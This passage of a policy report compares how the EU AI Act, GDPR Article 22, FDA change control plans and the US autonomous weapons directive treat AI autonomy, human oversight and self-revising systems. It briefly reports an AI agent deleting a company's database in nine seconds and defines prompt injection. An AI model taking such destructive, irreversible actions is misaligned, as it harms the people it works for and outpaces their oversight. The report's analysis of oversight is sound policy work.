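These provisions come closest to treating autonomy as the authority to revise one's own decisions. They are easier to apply to a retraining schedule than to an agent that saves notes, because nobody can describe in advance every note the agent will write. The provider could list the permitted kinds of note, but it would then have to classify each note correctly.

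For credit scoring and most other purposes on the list, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body. It can therefore decide both which future changes are acceptable and whether its plan for them is good enough. National authorities can investigate, but the provider does not need their approval for the plan first.

### Whether the Act is ready for agents

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) accepts that the Act covers agents in principle but argues that its requirements fit them badly. Its main example for oversight is the stop button. An agent that places orders or sends money may act irreversibly and too fast for anyone to follow, and there may be no safe state to return it to. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a stop button would have helped little.

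They find similar problems elsewhere in the Act:

- Its accuracy requirement assumes that outputs are right or wrong. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and there may be no single correct answer.
- Its privacy safeguards assume that developers assemble a dataset before the system goes live, whereas an agent keeps collecting data as it works.
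- Its list of attacks that providers must guard against does not name prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

The Commission responds that the existing definitions bring agents under the rules, and that its AI Office is monitoring developments and commissioning work on how to evaluate agents. The Act also addresses some of the criticism. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 15 allows for backups and fail-safe plans, so oversight does not depend on human attention alone. Article 15 also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which could include prompt injection.

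These answers establish that the law covers agents, but not how a provider can comply if its agent can act quickly and irreversibly. Gardhouse and Oueslati want technical standards and official guidance rather than a new law, and the delay to December 2027 leaves some time to write them. Until then, providers may do best to design in a safe state. At the bank, a stop button is useful because released payments wait for the hourly batch. If they left at once, the button would stop only the next payment.

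### When a credit score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU Court of Justice reads the article as a general prohibition, so a person does not have to object for it to apply.

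There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but this check comes after the decision and only if the person asks for it.

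Article 22 therefore assumes the same sense of autonomy as the AI Act's definition, but applies it to one decision at a time. The test is whether a person took part in the decision and how much was at stake, regardless of how capable the software is or whether it can revise itself. Freezing a customer's only account for a month might well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, while delaying one small payment for an hour probably would not.

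The word "solely" leaves an obvious way round the rule, and the court dealt with one version of it in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay, and sells them to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated her score, it gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but not the weights of the factors, which it considered a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lenders decided whom to accept.

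The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led the lender to refuse a consumer loan.

The court reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would have left a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty under Article 22. Counting the score as the decision places that duty on SCHUFA, which can explain the score.

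The ruling recognises in law what the Santander researchers call selection power, which is software's ability to settle an outcome even when someone else formally chooses. The ruling could also matter for agents, since a company may buy an agent's assessment from a supplier and have its own employee make the final choice.

The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications with scores below its usual cut-off. If its loan officers accept only three, the score has effectively determined the outcome for the rest, unless the lender has records showing that the officers considered each case and agreed with the score. If they accept 200 after looking at other evidence, the lender has a good argument that its officers make the decisions.

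Article 22 has no special rule for software that changes. If the lender's agent rewrites its scoring method, the same test still applies to its decisions. Other parts of the GDPR can require an organisation to assess the risks of its data processing and to review that assessment when the risks change.

### Approving medical changes in advance

When a company makes a significant change to a medical device, it normally needs another FDA review. This is slow for software that could improve with every new batch of patient data. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain future changes along with the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

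The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices asks for three parts:

1. **A description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It also states whether software or staff will implement them, and whether all devices will receive the same version or each hospital may get its own.
2. **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The tests must have acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
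3. **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The last part addresses updates that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as when the payments agent both raises its threshold and drops account age from the score.

Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for radiologists who read every scan. The FDA has authorised it for scanners from two manufacturers. Under its plan, the company may retrain the model to work with a third manufacturer's scanners. The new version must detect at least 90% of cancers and correctly clear at least 85% of healthy women on a fixed set of test scans. It must also do no worse than the old version on the original scanners.

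The company retrains the model, which then detects 92% of cancers, clears 87% of healthy women and does as well as before on the old scanners. This change is within the plan, so the company can release it after updating the instructions for users. If the model had detected only 88% of cancers, the company could not have released it under the plan, even though the plan describes that kind of change.

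Now suppose the company wants the software to clear the lowest-risk scans without a radiologist. This change is outside the plan because it gives the device a new intended use. The company would need a new submission even if the model's weights stayed the same and people had only given it more authority.

Of the four rules, this one is closest to autonomy as authority to revise the system. It limits which revisions may happen without new approval from the regulator. It has little bearing on whether a doctor must approve each result, which depends on the device's authorised use. The regulator also delegates authority in writing, by approving the limits before the manufacturer acts within them.

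The FDA checks the plan, but the manufacturer runs the tests on each new version. The plan still limits the manufacturer, which cannot lower the pass mark after seeing a disappointing result. The bank could likewise let its agent set the threshold between 35 and 45 only if each new figure passes a fixed test on last month's confirmed frauds. This approach suits a small number of changes that can be specified beforehand. It would not suit an agent that invents new tools for itself, because the agent could not describe them to a regulator a year in advance.

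### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it.

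A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, suggest them to the operator, rank those the operator has selected and decide when to fire. The directive does not apply to cyber operations or unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover a software agent that attacks an enemy's computers.

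This definition again treats autonomy as acting without the user, and it doesn't require learning or even modern AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that could find and destroy radar transmitters by itself and arguably meets the definition.

In practice, classification also depends on how much authority a system is given. The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack, so the military can field the drones as semi-autonomous weapons even though they could be autonomous ones.

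All these weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. For example, a ship's crew defending against a volley of missiles has less time to decide than a drone crew watching a building.

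The standard does not require a person to approve each shot. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many Pentagon colleagues wrongly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new version for leaving key terms ambiguous.

### Two reviews, with exemptions

As its strongest check, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The military needs a second approval before fielding the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering.

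At the first stage, the officials verify that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends, and that the weapon will stop or prompt the operator for input if it cannot stay within those limits. Before fielding, they verify that tests under realistic conditions support the design, that operators have proper training and clear controls, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Each stage also includes a legal review.

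Several kinds of weapon do not need these approvals, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress has since required the department to report any waiver.

Little public evidence shows how well the review works. In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the review. The department may have proposed no weapon that needed one, or it may have granted waivers.

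An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Smaller changes after operational testing still require further tests to confirm that critical safety features work as before. The directive has no separate rules for weapons that revise themselves. Read literally, its testing rules would cover such revisions too, which would make frequent self-revision in the field very hard to justify.

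### Changes under way in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control, meaning that they can monitor a system and take corrective action, not that they must approve each action. The deadline for the update fell in early September, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 wording.

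Others want the directive to cover more than weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. This would matter for AI agents, which are more likely to draw up a list of targets than to steer a missile. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that, during the Senate's work on the bill, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep people in authority over lethal force. Both measures were still proposals in June.

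Monitoring may be the weakest part of the system in practice, and nobody can order a new review of a changed AI system without noticing the change. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned separate, non-binding guidelines, and not all the projects were weapons.

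### The four rules side by side

| Rule | Sense of autonomy | Who checks, and when | When the system changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Acting without people | The provider, or an outside body for some systems, before sale; the user's staff during operation | New assessment after a substantial change, unless the provider planned it from the start |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Acting without people, in one decision | A person, before the decision; under some exceptions, afterwards and on request | No special rule; each new decision must comply |
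| FDA change control plans | Authority to revise the system | The FDA, before authorisation; the manufacturer, before each update | Changes within the plan may go ahead; other significant changes need a new submission |
| Directive 3000.09 | Acting without an operator, within delegated limits | Senior officials, before development and before fielding | Further tests, and a new senior review if the weapon leaves its approved scope |

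None of the four adopts ISO's definition, under which a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or field of use. Lawmakers have mostly regulated systems that act alone for purposes people gave them.

Article 22 is the only one of the four rules that generally requires a person to be involved in individual decisions. The others rely mainly on someone approving the system, or the limits on its changes, in advance, as Ghanem's action envelope does. This makes the rules practical for fast systems but leaves many individual decisions unchecked.

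The rules also differ in how they would treat a person who approves everything. Suppose a loan officer accepts every recommendation from an agent within two seconds. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count as human involvement under Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But her approval looks the same on paper as a careful reviewer's, and a rejected applicant cannot see how long she took.

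Under the AI Act, the provider could point to an override button and a warning about automation bias, and the lender could point to its reviewer's training and formal authority. A regulator could reply that oversight must be effective, but the Act doesn't specify what share of errors the reviewer must catch. The FDA's plans have little effect on her counterpart in medicine, because they govern changes to the software, not how carefully a radiologist reads its results.

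The directive gives the most weight to a nominal check. An operator who accepts every target the software suggests has still selected the targets, so the weapon can remain semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Just Security also raises a problem with groups of targets. Suppose aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of tanks and, 20 minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it, but the formation scatters before they arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for the individual tanks under the original approval.

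People often miss errors that they had the power to stop, so the wording of these rules matters less than the evidence regulators ask for. Regulators could require organisations to test reviewers with planted errors and report how many the reviewers reject. The bank could use fraudulent test payments, a lender could use test applications, and a military could run the test in exercises.
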